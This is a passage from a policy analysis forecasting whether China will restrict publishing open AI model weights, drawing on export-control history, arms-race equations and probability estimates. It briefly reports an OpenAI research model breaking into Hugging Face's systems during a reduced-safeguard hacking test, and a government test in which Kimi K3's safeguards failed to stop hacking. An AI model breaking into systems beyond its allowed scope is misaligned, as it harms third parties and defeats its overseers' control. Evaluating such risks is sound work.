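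The timing also fits fairly well. By one estimate, Chinese open models are six or seven months behind the American frontier in hacking skill, and Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. If the lag holds, a Chinese developer could publish a model of comparable skill in October or November. Mythos was an unusually large advance, so catching up may take longer than the average lag.

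The draft's treatment of open release is harder to explain by fear of misuse. Downloading would be the easiest way for a foreign criminal to get a capable Chinese model, yet the draft gives open release an automatic licence. It still requires an ordinary licence to install a model on a known customer's servers, where misuse is easier to trace.

The American and British government test of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not prevent hacking attempts, but also that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking. The first result gives Beijing a reason to worry about publishing a stronger successor, because nobody can repair the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded. The second gives it a reason to wait before imposing restrictions, since a serious attacker could find a better model elsewhere. Chinese officials seem to have given more weight to the second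 result when drafting the controls, or to have reached the same view on their own. Foreign governments ran the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what Beijing believed.

Fear of misuse therefore explains the bans on narrow attack technology but little about the rules for large models. If that fear becomes the stronger motive, officials would have more reason to change the automatic licence than any other part of the draft.

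#### Keeping valuable technology at home

Seventeen of the 40 entries concern solar power and biomedicine. These entries fit an effort to keep production methods in China, but they make no sense as a response to an order about chatbots, and only a few have much to do with hostile use. The previous revision, in July 2025, added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET took as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in them. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times said the new draft was needed because China, which once mainly imported technology, now also exports it and has to stop core technologies from leaking out.

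The draft's details support the same conclusion. It restricts exports of methods but not of products. Its requirement that a technology rank in the world's top ten measures commercial and technical value as much as danger, and MOFCOM plans to lift controls on technologies that have fallen behind. The registration duty covers foreign takeovers of companies that own a technology, not hacking.

Open release gives away less technology than it seems to. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a finished model but not the training data, failed experiments or engineering needed to build the next one. The draft's emphasis on training methods and computing clusters would protect the means of building new models. But a government that cared only about commercial advantage would hardly give finished models to its competitors, so the automatic licence must also partly reflect Beijing's wish for influence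 abroad, which Xi Jinping repeated in July.

#### Something to bargain with

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met, and their governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Li wrote in July that the upcoming dialogue reflected a change in the rivalry more than an easing of it, because both governments were tightening control over frontier AI. News in July of possible Chinese controls could have strengthened Beijing's position before the meeting.

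If that was the plan, it would have made more sense to publish the draft before the summit than after it. The draft came out while the truce on minerals was up for renewal, and its comment period ran until 15 November, so China could have used it in those talks instead. But the extensions of 9 and 24 November concerned minerals and the American rule on subsidiaries, and neither government announced any exchange involving AI models.

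Chinese open weights would also be a poor bargaining chip. In July, officials and politicians in Washington were discussing whether to keep Chinese models out of the United States, so some of them would have welcomed a threat to withhold the models. Start-ups and universities would suffer more, but they don't take part in the negotiations. Diplomacy may still have affected the timing of the draft. The companies had been talking to MOFCOM since June, but the ministry had published nothing by the end of July, and if it wanted a quiet summit, it had good reason to wait until October.

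#### How much room is left for retaliation

Keeping technology at home explains the most about the draft's breadth and structure, and fear of misuse explains its strictest bans. A rough calculation can show how likely it remains that the controls on models were mainly a reply to Washington. Suppose that someone who had not yet seen the draft put this chance at 40 percent, which is odds of 2 to 3. Three features of the record should then change the odds:

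- A reply would exempt services perhaps one time in five, and a control with another motive two times in three. This multiplies the odds by 0.3.
- A reply would come bundled with unrelated solar and medical entries perhaps one time in three, and another kind of control two times in three. This multiplies them by 0.5.
- Talks that began in June are perhaps twice as likely if the June order prompted them. This multiplies them by 2.

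The new odds are

2/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2,

or a chance of one in six. The inputs are judgements, and the exemption for services and the unrelated entries are not really separate clues, because a ministry doing a general revision would probably write both. Counting them as one clue, with a factor of 0.3, raises the chance to about 29 percent. Someone who started out more suspicious of Beijing would end higher still.

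These figures concern the main motive. The American order is much more likely to have had some influence, because it came in the month the talks began and showed Chinese officials that a government could cut off a leading model overnight.

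## How the cases compare and what forecast they support

In six of eleven cases since 1948 in which the United States withheld technology or business from other countries, the other side restricted something of its own, but it never stopped its own people from publishing. Based on that record and on assumptions that readers can change, the chance that China restricts the publication of leading model weights by the end of 2027 is about 13 percent. The chance is about 22 percent if Washington cuts Chinese users off from a frontier model and about 10 percent if it doesn't. The American limit itself accounts for less than half of that gap.

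### Eleven American measures

| American measure | What it withheld | Could the target copy it? | What the target could withhold | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery ban of 1948, then COCOM | Machines, later computers | Slowly | Manganese and chrome ores | Probably a reciprocal restriction, then substitution | About a year |
| Encryption controls, 1990s | Strong encryption | Yes, almost at once | Very little | Substitution, more openness | Months to years |
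| Weakened civilian GPS, until 2000 | Accurate positioning | No | Nothing comparable | Substitution, with free signals | Years |
| Order against TikTok, August 2020 | The American market | No | The app's recommendation technology | Reciprocal restriction | 22 days |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chips and chipmaking tools | Slowly | Critical minerals | Substitution, more openness, then a reciprocal restriction | 269 days |
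| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | More chips | Slowly | Critical minerals | Reciprocal restriction | 3 days |
| Memory and tool controls, December 2024 | Memory chips and tools | Slowly | Critical minerals | Reciprocal restriction | 1 day |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips and closed weights | Weights only by theft | Minerals, open weights | Protest only | – |
| 50 percent ownership rule, September 2025 | Exports to subsidiaries | Slowly | Critical minerals | Reciprocal restriction | 10 days |
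| Order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Use through a service | Partly, by distillation | Minerals, open weights | None that was clearly a reply | – |
| Data centre rule, November 2026 | Rented chips | No | Minerals, open weights | None by 5 December | – |

The comparison excludes the tariffs of February and April 2025 because they taxed trade without withholding technology. China responded to both within three days by requiring licences for minerals, so including them would raise the count of reciprocal restrictions to eight of thirteen cases. The TikTok order fits less well than the other cases, since Washington threatened a Chinese app's business without denying China any technology, but the comparison includes it because Beijing responded with a control on software.

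The targets restricted their own exports when they sold something the other side wanted and could withhold it from particular buyers. They built or bought replacements in almost every case where they had time. When the replacement was software or a radio signal, which costs almost nothing to share, they often gave it away. China's delay in responding also fell from nine months to a few days once it had the laws and lists in place.

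The Soviet manganese cut is an exception in one respect, because other countries could mine the ore and the cut achieved little. The three measures of 2025 and 2026 that drew no clear response are a bigger problem for anyone who expects retaliation. The Diffusion Rule had not yet harmed any Chinese company when BIS withdrew it, and the two measures of 2026 came during the minerals truce, which Beijing wanted to keep.

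TikTok is the best precedent for a Chinese restriction on AI models, but it involved a private transfer of technology rather than a public release. ByteDance had never published its recommendation technology, and an American buyer of the app would have needed it. A company that installs a private model on one foreign customer's servers is also transferring unpublished technology, and China's October draft would require an ordinary licence for that. Nobody in the eleven cases responded to an American measure by forbidding a public release.

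### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who also pioneered numerical weather forecasting, described arms races in the 1930s with two equations. They work for any contest in which each side reacts to the other. Let x be the amount of restriction that the United States has in force against China, and y the amount that China has in force against the United States. Then

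dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = b·x − n·y + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's restrictions grow. The terms a and b measure reaction, or how much each country adds in response to the other's restrictions. The terms m and n measure fatigue, the burden that restrictions place on the country imposing them, which grows with their size. The terms g and h, which Richardson called grievances, stand for whatever would make a country restrict even if its rival restricted nothing, such as fear of misuse.

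Restrictions level off if fatigue outweighs reaction (m × n > a × b). Otherwise they grow without limit. Suppose both countries start with no restrictions, have a grievance of 1 and a fatigue of 0.4, and adjust once every round. With a reaction of 0.2 on both sides, each country's restrictions level off at 5. With a reaction of 0.5, they keep growing.

| Round | Restrictions per country, reaction 0.2 | Restrictions per country, reaction 0.5 |
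|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |

The two kinds of contest look the same in the first round and similar in the second, so it is hard to tell from only a few exchanges which kind is under way.

These equations fit the minerals case quite well. MOFCOM can tighten or loosen licences by degrees, and a shortage hurts American factories, which gives Washington a reason to react. The reaction terms were clearly large in 2025. A speaker in CSIS's *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions* said that tariffs had risen so high that the Chinese felt they had no choice but to retaliate. Fatigue is visible too, since lost sales and new foreign mines make a long embargo expensive. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) uses game theory to explore why China may favour only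 temporary limits. The equations do leave out negotiation, so no fatigue term would have predicted how the escalation of October 2025 ended, with the two presidents meeting and suspending their measures together.

The equations fit model weights poorly in several ways. Beijing can't withhold a public download from Americans alone, so the fatigue term is high. Some American officials want Chinese models kept out anyway, which puts Washington's reaction, a, near zero. China's reaction, b, could be negative if losing access to closed foreign models makes open ones more useful to it.

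A negative b has a surprising effect. Take a = 0, m = 0.4 and g = 1, so that American restrictions settle at 2.5. Give China a fatigue of 0.8, a grievance of 0.5 and a reaction of −0.1. Chinese restrictions on weights then settle at

(0.5 − 0.1 × 2.5) / 0.8 ≈ 0.31.

With no American restrictions, Chinese restrictions would settle at 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.63, twice as high. Nobody knows the true values, but the example shows that the forecast has to estimate two of them, China's grievance (h) and its reaction (b). The grievance determines how likely a Chinese restriction is without any American limit, and the reaction determines how much an American limit raises or lowers that likelihood.

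### A base rate for reciprocity

In the forecast question, R means that China restricts the publication of leading models at level 3 or 4 by the end of 2027, and L means that an American order cuts Chinese users off from a frontier model for at least thirty days.

None of the eleven targets restricted publication in reply, but a count of zero doesn't make the chance zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction, known as the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gives

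(0 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 1/13 ≈ 8 percent.

Adding half a success and half a failure, a correction many statisticians prefer, gives about 4 percent. Rounded to 5 percent, this is the estimated chance that an American limit by itself would cause a restriction that would not otherwise have happened. The estimate is uncertain because, with so few cases, it depends heavily on the choice of correction.

### With and without an American limit

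China might also restrict weights for its own reasons, and a single shock could push both governments to act at once. In this forecast, a shock is an attack carried out with a downloaded model, or a test showing that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, serious enough to alarm both governments. The starting values below are assumptions that leave out the October draft, which is added afterwards as evidence.

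| Assumption, for the period to 31 December 2027 | Value |
|---|---|
| A shock occurs | 20% |
| Washington imposes L if there is a shock | 50% |
| Washington imposes L if there is none | 20% |
| Beijing restricts publication after a shock, with no American limit | 30% |
| Beijing restricts publication without a shock or an American limit | 5% |
| An American limit by itself draws a restriction that was not coming | 5% |

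Models capable of causing a shock will probably exist. Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors large-scale dangers, put the chance of a Chinese model on the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027 at 73 percent, with a range of 65 to 80. In April its forecasters expected, on average, an open model with the abilities of Mythos by 15 December 2026, although one of them has since said a chip shortage could hold Chinese developers back. But a dangerous model can exist long before anyone does spectacular damage with it, so the table puts the chance of a shock at 20 percent.

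The 30 percent estimate for Beijing's response reflects disagreement about what officials would do after a major incident. Webster reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested they could well stop the most advanced open releases. Webster notes that they could instead require safer training and let releases continue. The 5 percent estimate without a shock is low but should not be zero, because the options in the ministry's summer talks went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS.

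The arithmetic starts with how likely an American limit is:

P(L) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

A shock makes a limit more likely, so a limit is also a sign that there has been a shock. The chance of a shock is 0.10 / 0.26, or 38.5 percent, given a limit, and 0.10 / 0.74, or 13.5 percent, without one. That gives

P(R | not L) = 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.05 ≈ 8 percent.

With a limit in force, the 5 percent chance of a reply applies to the cases in which Beijing would not have acted anyway. The chance of a restriction rises from 30 to 33.5 percent after a shock, and from 5 to 9.75 percent without one:

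P(R | L) = 0.385 × 0.335 + 0.615 × 0.0975 ≈ 19 percent.

The gap is about 11 points, but most of it exists because shocks lead to both American limits and Chinese restrictions. To isolate what the limit does, hold the chance of a shock at 20 percent in both cases. If Washington imposed the limit regardless of events, the chance of a Chinese restriction would be

0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.0975 = 14.5 percent,

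and if it never did, the chance would be

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10 percent.

The limit itself therefore adds between four and five points.

### What the October draft adds

Under these assumptions, the chance that Beijing would restrict publication was about 11 percent before the draft, averaged over scenarios with and without an American limit. To update that estimate using Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the probability of the evidence if Beijing is going to restrict publication, divided by its probability if Beijing isn't. The ministries could have treated publication in three ways, and the percentages below are also assumptions.

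| What the draft could have done about publishing weights | If Beijing will restrict by the end of 2027 | If it will not | Factor | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it alone | 35% | 70% | 0.5 | 6% |
| Promised an automatic licence | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 15% |
| Required a case-by-case licence, or banned it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 43% |

The ministries' choice of an automatic licence is only mild evidence that they will restrict models later. A government that expects to refuse permission one day needs an application process, so it might well begin this way, but a government that only wants to know what its companies are releasing would do the same. The draft also gives officials at least one other way to restrict models. It would control models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state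 media says*. A ministry that wanted to hold back a model below the size threshold could look for such data in its training set.

Companies then registered within days, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. A start this smooth has perhaps an 80 percent chance if Beijing intends to restrict open-weight models and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds of restriction by about 0.85. Together the two pieces of evidence multiply those odds by about 1.2. The overall chance of restriction is then 13 percent, with 22 percent if there is an American limit and 10 percent if there isn't. The limit itself still raises the chance by about five points, from 12 to 17 percent.

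China's own history provides a rough check on the 13 percent forecast. Chinese developers have been publishing the weights of large models since GLM-130B in August 2022, which is 52 months, or four times the forecast period. The government did not restrict publication at level 3 or 4 in any of those four periods. From four periods without such a restriction, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 6 chance, or 17 percent, for the next one, and the half-case version gives 10 percent. The record is weaker evidence against a future restriction than it looks, because in the early years there was little worth restricting. But observers have been predicting a clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and the releases have continued. Webster compares such predictions to American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy.

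### How the result moves

Each row in the table below changes only one assumption. The last column shows the effect of the access limit alone, with the chance of a shock held constant.

| Change | With an American limit | Without one | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 10% | +5 points |
| Chance of a shock 10% | 17% | 8% | +5 |
| Chance of a shock 40% | 28% | 14% | +5 |
| Beijing restricts after a shock 10% | 14% | 7% | +5 |
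| Beijing restricts after a shock 60% | 34% | 15% | +5 |
| Beijing restricts without a shock 2% | 20% | 7% | +5 |
| Beijing restricts without a shock 15% | 28% | 20% | +5 |
| The limit never draws a reply | 17% | 10% | 0 |
| The limit draws a reply 20% of the time | 36% | 10% | +20 |
| The limit makes Beijing a third less likely to restrict | 11% | 10% | −4 |
| The October evidence halves the odds | 10% | 4% | +3 |
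| The October evidence triples the odds | 41% | 22% | +9 |

The chance of a Chinese restriction depends on nearly every factor, while the effect of an American limit on that chance depends mostly on how readily Beijing would respond to it. In the row where the limit discourages a restriction, it lowers the chance by four points because it makes open models more valuable to China. Because of shocks, however, restrictions are still slightly more common in worlds with a limit than in worlds without one. An analyst in 2028 who simply compares outcomes with and without American limits could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

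### Levels 1 to 2 and levels 3 to 4

| Outcome by 31 December 2027 | With an American limit | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or 4 takes effect at some point | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Level 1 or 2 at the end, and never higher | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| Level 0 at the end, and never above level 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The middle row needs hardly any forecasting, because China has been at level 1 since 16 October. It is less certain whether China will reach level 2, which happens when the revised catalogue takes effect with the automatic licence intact. The October draft would be final in late April 2027 at the pace of the 2025 revision, or in early October at the pace of the revision that MOFCOM proposed in December 2022, which took almost a year. Both dates fall within the period, so about 71 of the 83 percentage points go to level 2 and 12 to level 1.

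An American limit would have little effect on the probabilities of levels 1 and 2, because Beijing introduced registration when no such limit was in force. The 4 percent for level 0 covers the chance that the ministries drop publication from the final list after complaints from the companies.

### Other people's forecasts

No published forecast or prediction market directly addresses whether China will restrict the release of open weights, or whether American limits would lead it to do so. The closest ones are about American policy.

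Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* is a play-money market that opened after the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It resolves yes if Washington issues a binding limit on any other American company's model before 2027, even if the order only stops the company from serving the model in China or the government withdraws it a day later. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers only those two companies and excludes limits aimed solely at countries already under broad American controls. An order directed at China alone would therefore resolve the first market as yes and leave the second unaffected.

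Three older questions come from Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from volunteers. *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* compares how new American law treats open and closed AI. *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* covered how many countries the United States would cut off. *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls* (2025) covers Chinese limits on minerals used in chips other than gallium and germanium. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, which a different crowd answered, covered chips, cloud computing and model weights from May to December 2025.

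| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: new US limit on another American model by the end of 2026 | 52% | 23 | 17 June 2026 |
| Manifold: compulsory limit on an OpenAI or xAI model by the end of 2026 | 40% | 5 | 17 June 2026 |
| Metaculus: US law stricter on open than on closed AI before 2028 | 25% | 10 | October 2024 |
| Metaculus: US denies trained models to at least 100 countries before 2026 | 10% | 13 | December 2024 |
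| Metaculus: new Chinese controls on another chip mineral by the end of 2030 | 78.5% | 2 | October 2025 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: new broad US controls between May and December 2025 | 5% | A crowd | At closing |

These numbers deserve little weight. On the busier Manifold market, one bet of 146 units of play money moved the price from 50 to 57 percent, and both Manifold prices date from the week after the June order, when another order seemed most likely. The RAND crowd was right, since no broad new control came in those months. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, and its questions are now a read-only archive.

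A forecast depends as much on the question's wording as on the forecasters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) ran until 31 July 2026, a period that included the shutdown of Fable 5. But a control limited to a single company did not count, and the order applied only to Anthropic. The most dramatic American action on a frontier model so far would probably not have resolved the question as yes.

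The 52 percent on Manifold is twice the 26 percent assumed here for an American limit, although it covers a shorter period. The Manifold question is also broader, covering any country, any duration and every American model but two. If the chance that Washington would cut off Chinese users for thirty days were also 52 percent (80 percent after a shock and 45 percent otherwise), the overall chance of a Chinese restriction would rise only from 13 to 14 percent.

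### Objections

The eleven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Eight belong to one dispute between Washington and Beijing since 2020, in which each measure shaped the next. Counting that dispute, COCOM, encryption and satellite navigation as one case each would leave four. The rule of succession would then put the chance of a reply at 1 in 6 instead of 5 percent. The forecast with an American limit would rise to 33 percent, and the limit's own effect to about 17 percentage points. This is the strongest objection to the numbers, and nothing in the record rules out the higher figure. The forecast stays near the lower one for a reason the count doesn't capture, which is that Beijing would gain little leverage by withholding weights.

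The United States is also on one side of every case. A dispute between two of its allies suggests that the pattern extends beyond conflicts involving the United States. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded eleven weeks later by taking Japan off its own list of trusted trading partners, and it spent heavily on domestic suppliers to replace the imports. Neither measure affected what Korean engineers could publish. Still, a dispute between two allied democracies is weak evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party would do under pressure.

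Many of the restrictions had several causes, so sorting them into "reply" and "not a reply" oversimplifies. In CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*, about 65 percent of respondents thought China's economic measures against the United States were both offensive and defensive, and fewer than 10 percent thought them mainly defensive. Counting the manganese cut and the gallium licences as independent decisions would lower the reciprocal restrictions from six to four of eleven, but would not change the count of zero on which the forecast is based. Treating the October draft as a reply to the June order would not change that count either, because the draft stops at level 2.

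Commercial closures are another source of noise, and even companies that still publish their weights are divided over whether to continue. Technicians at Moonshot said that the research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. If the marketing team wins in 2027, the best Chinese weights could stop being public without any government restriction to count in the forecast, and many people would still blame Beijing or Washington.

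The last difficulty is that Beijing may not see an American limit as aimed at China. The June order applied to every foreigner, and Fortune (2026) quoted Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research calling it "a great move for China". Chinese companies already had the four most-used models on OpenRouter that week. A limit on all foreigners sends customers to Chinese developers, which gives Beijing a reason to let them keep publishing their models. Those developers would not gain the same foreign customers if the limit covered only Chinese users, and Beijing would be much less likely to mistake its target.

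The forecast treats a limit on China alone and a limit on all foreigners as the same event, so its 5 percent is an average of the two. Splitting it into 8 percent for a limit on China alone and 2 percent for a limit on all foreigners would fit the argument better. Washington would probably choose to limit China alone, since that is easier to carry out and upsets no allies. In that case the chance of a Chinese restriction after an American limit is nearer 25 percent than 22.

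## What would follow if both sides restricted models

An American limit on Chinese users and a Chinese limit on publishing weights would do more harm together than separately, because people who lose access to one country's models can fall back on the other's. On the forecast's assumptions, the chance that both happen by the end of 2027 is about 6 percent (0.26 × 0.22). Alternatively, China's licensing could stay a formality, American developers could respond to Chinese limits by publishing more weights, or the two governments could agree on a rule that covers only the most dangerous models.

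A licence that stays a formality would leave everyone roughly where they are now. The other outcomes would affect people differently:

| Who | Both sides close | China closes, American developers publish more | Agreed rule on the most dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with little skill | Lose most | Wait a few months longer | Lose the most dangerous models |
| Government hackers | Gain on weaker defenders | Little change | Little change |
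| Small defenders, such as hospitals | Lose new models they can run themselves | Get slightly weaker models | Lose the strongest tools unless the rule exempts them |
| Researchers outside the big laboratories | Lose new models to study | Get slightly weaker models | Lose a few models |
| Start-ups that build on Chinese models | Pay more or use ageing models | Have to switch | Little change |
| Countries without a frontier developer | Have to choose a bloc | Depend more on American developers | Gain if they have a say in the rule |

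### How fast released weights would age

Kimi K3.1 Pro and every earlier open model would stay in circulation whatever the governments did. If nobody released a better open model, K3.1 Pro's lag behind the closed frontier would grow from 93 days in early December 2026 to 486 days, or about 16 months, by the end of 2027.

If China alone stopped releasing open models, the gap would grow much less. At the current lag of 84 days, an American open model would match K3.1 Pro by about 25 February 2027. Open models would then stay about six months behind the closed frontier, instead of three.

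A model that sorts invoices today will still sort them in 2028. Security work would suffer sooner from a lack of new models, because attackers may be using newer ones. But the restrictions would also get harder to maintain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a newcomer could match K3.1 Pro with a quarter of the computing after 16 months, and a company in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could publish the resulting model.

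### Licensing that stays a formality

This is the most likely outcome and takes the fewest steps. The ministries confirm the automatic licence, developers apply, and MOFCOM approves each release within days.

The best early sign of restriction is the time between a model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) dates five releases. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced. Kimi K3's weights followed after 11 days, and OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. If Chinese developers keep publishing within a couple of weeks, the licence is a formality. A longer delay at one company may only mean it wants to sell access first, but longer delays at several companies at once would suggest officials are examining the models.

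### Two closed blocs

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes steps that both governments had taken towards mutual closure by July 2026. Chinese authorities had tolerated researchers using American models through overseas proxies, but then told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. In the United States, two House committees were investigating Chinese models, the State Department had told embassies to warn other countries about them, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban the models from government devices.

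For both sides to restrict models, Washington would still have to stop American companies from using Chinese models and Chinese users from reaching American ones, and MOFCOM would have to start refusing licences to publish weights. The Defense Department already bans Chinese models from its own systems, so the sign to watch for is an American ban that covers private companies.

Such a ban would affect start-ups first. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in a customer service application, and that Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey also use Chinese models. In July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged Washington to treat a service run from China differently from public weights that an American company hosts itself. If Washington made that distinction, start-ups could keep their current Chinese models but would get no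 better ones; otherwise they would have to rebuild their products on other models.

Countries without a frontier developer would lose the most in the long run. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and most other countries with national AI programmes adapt someone else's open-weight model to their own languages and data. If both restricted their models, those programmes would have no better model to start from than the ones already released.

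Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as a hedge against losing closed models, open weights are more capable than people commonly assume but also more exposed to politics. They cite an American and British test in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. Only closed models had done that before, and the strongest of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. They also cite the limits on Chinese open models that the United States was considering in July. If the United States decided which foreign open models its companies and allies could use, a country might lose both American services and Chinese downloads because of decisions made in Washington.

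They advise keeping the weights in the country, along with machines that can run them. They estimate that running capable models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The hardware is a real expense, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, but training costs more. A single training run for a large frontier model will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

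Other countries would also have to choose between the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both powers' partnerships. Under China's draft, members of its World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier export terms. Those terms matter little while anyone can download the weights, but if MOFCOM began refusing licences, the terms could determine which countries got Chinese models.

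### Whom a withheld model delays

The usual argument for withholding an AI model is that it gains time. Commey examines who is delayed, using a mathematical model of a developer with four choices: offer the AI model only as a service, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

Three groups then respond. Skilled attackers, such as intelligence agencies, can steal weights, train on a hosted model's answers or find a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders have fewer such routes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The main variables are:

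| Variable | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute | 0.95 a year |
| λD | Rate at which ordinary defenders find one | 0.70 a year |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives earlier effects more weight | 0.35 a year |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers | 0.02 behind a service, 0.24 if published with safeguards |
| b | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 behind a service, 0.34 if published with safeguards |
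| I | One-time loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0.38 if published with safeguards |

Welfare is the discounted sum of benefits minus harm, less the one-time loss. The harm also includes a term that grows as attackers' abilities pull ahead of defenders'. If a developer withholds a model, the discounted time for which a group nevertheless has a substitute is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

That comes to 2.09 years for skilled attackers and 1.90 for defenders, an advantage of about two months for the attackers. Withholding therefore gives skilled attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λS > λD). If defenders are faster, publishing helps attackers more.

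Even when the condition holds, publishing may be the worse choice, because opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the model.

If a rival publishes an equivalent model, the release reaches every group at once. Commey's framework accounts for this possibility by adding the rival's rate of publication to each group's own rate. The table below applies this method to the baseline values and two delays from the current market. The middle column represents an American company withholding a model, since Chinese open models are roughly six months behind American closed ones at hacking. The last column represents a Chinese restriction and uses the American lag of 84 days.

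| Average wait for a substitute | Nobody publishes | Rival publishes after about 6 months | Rival publishes after about 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 12.6 months | 4.1 months | 2.3 months |
| Ordinary defenders | 17.1 months | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Opportunistic attackers | No end | 6.0 months | 2.8 months |
| Chance that selected defenders are ready first, with a one-year head start | 70% | 46% | 32% |

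If only Beijing restricted its models, it would delay a criminal by less than three months. If both countries did, the criminal would have to wait until someone else published a comparable model. Each country therefore gains much more from withholding a model when the other does too. But restrictions by both would also shut out ordinary defenders for longer than skilled attackers.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model would then deprive defenders of it without hindering the state. At the baseline values, publishing with safeguards would add 0.26 a year in benefits and 0.21 a year in misuse, and the one-time loss is equivalent to 0.13 a year. Publishing is better if defenders use the model to prevent at least 0.08 of harm a year, or about two fifths of the extra misuse.

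Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, a service in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, the service's share rose to 32 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for illustration and nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders need.

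The model also leaves out several things that matter for two rival governments. It treats the AI model as already trained, so closure has no effect on what developers build next. It assumes that each substitute is either good enough or useless, and that anyone who can download the weights can run them, at least in the baseline. One developer makes one decision, so neither government can react to the other.

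### Less misuse or more concentrated power

Misuse would fall in a way it can't if only one country restricted its models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* explains why many in Washington probably think so. If only the United States restricted its most dangerous models, terrorists and criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese ones, and vice versa. The case for restrictions by both countries is strongest for weapons that an amateur could build only with a model's help. It is weaker for hacking in general, since Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available and criminals can abuse hosted models through ordinary accounts.

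Mutual closure would also leave the best models with two governments and a few companies. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* complained in June 2026 that even the most engaged analysts knew little about Anthropic's Mythos and expected more models like it. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies warned that a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Researchers could still send questions to a closed model, but its owner could block them or change the model during a study.

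Restricting open-weight models can also leave defenders without help in an emergency. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model, running a hacking test with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The team then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Better access rules for emergency responders would have helped too, but a small hospital or a foreign government can't count on getting such access.

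Companies' advice on this question is rarely neutral. A developer that sells access profits from keeping models closed, even when that adds no security. One that wants its model to become a standard may release its weights too readily, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

The misuse argument is persuasive only for the few models that could help an amateur cause mass harm, but the danger of concentrated power grows with every model the two governments close. Restricting many models on both sides would probably do more harm than good, though restricting only those few could be worthwhile.

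### China closes and American developers publish more

American companies could also fill the gap that China would leave. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that American laboratories responded to R1 partly by publishing open-weight models of their own. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

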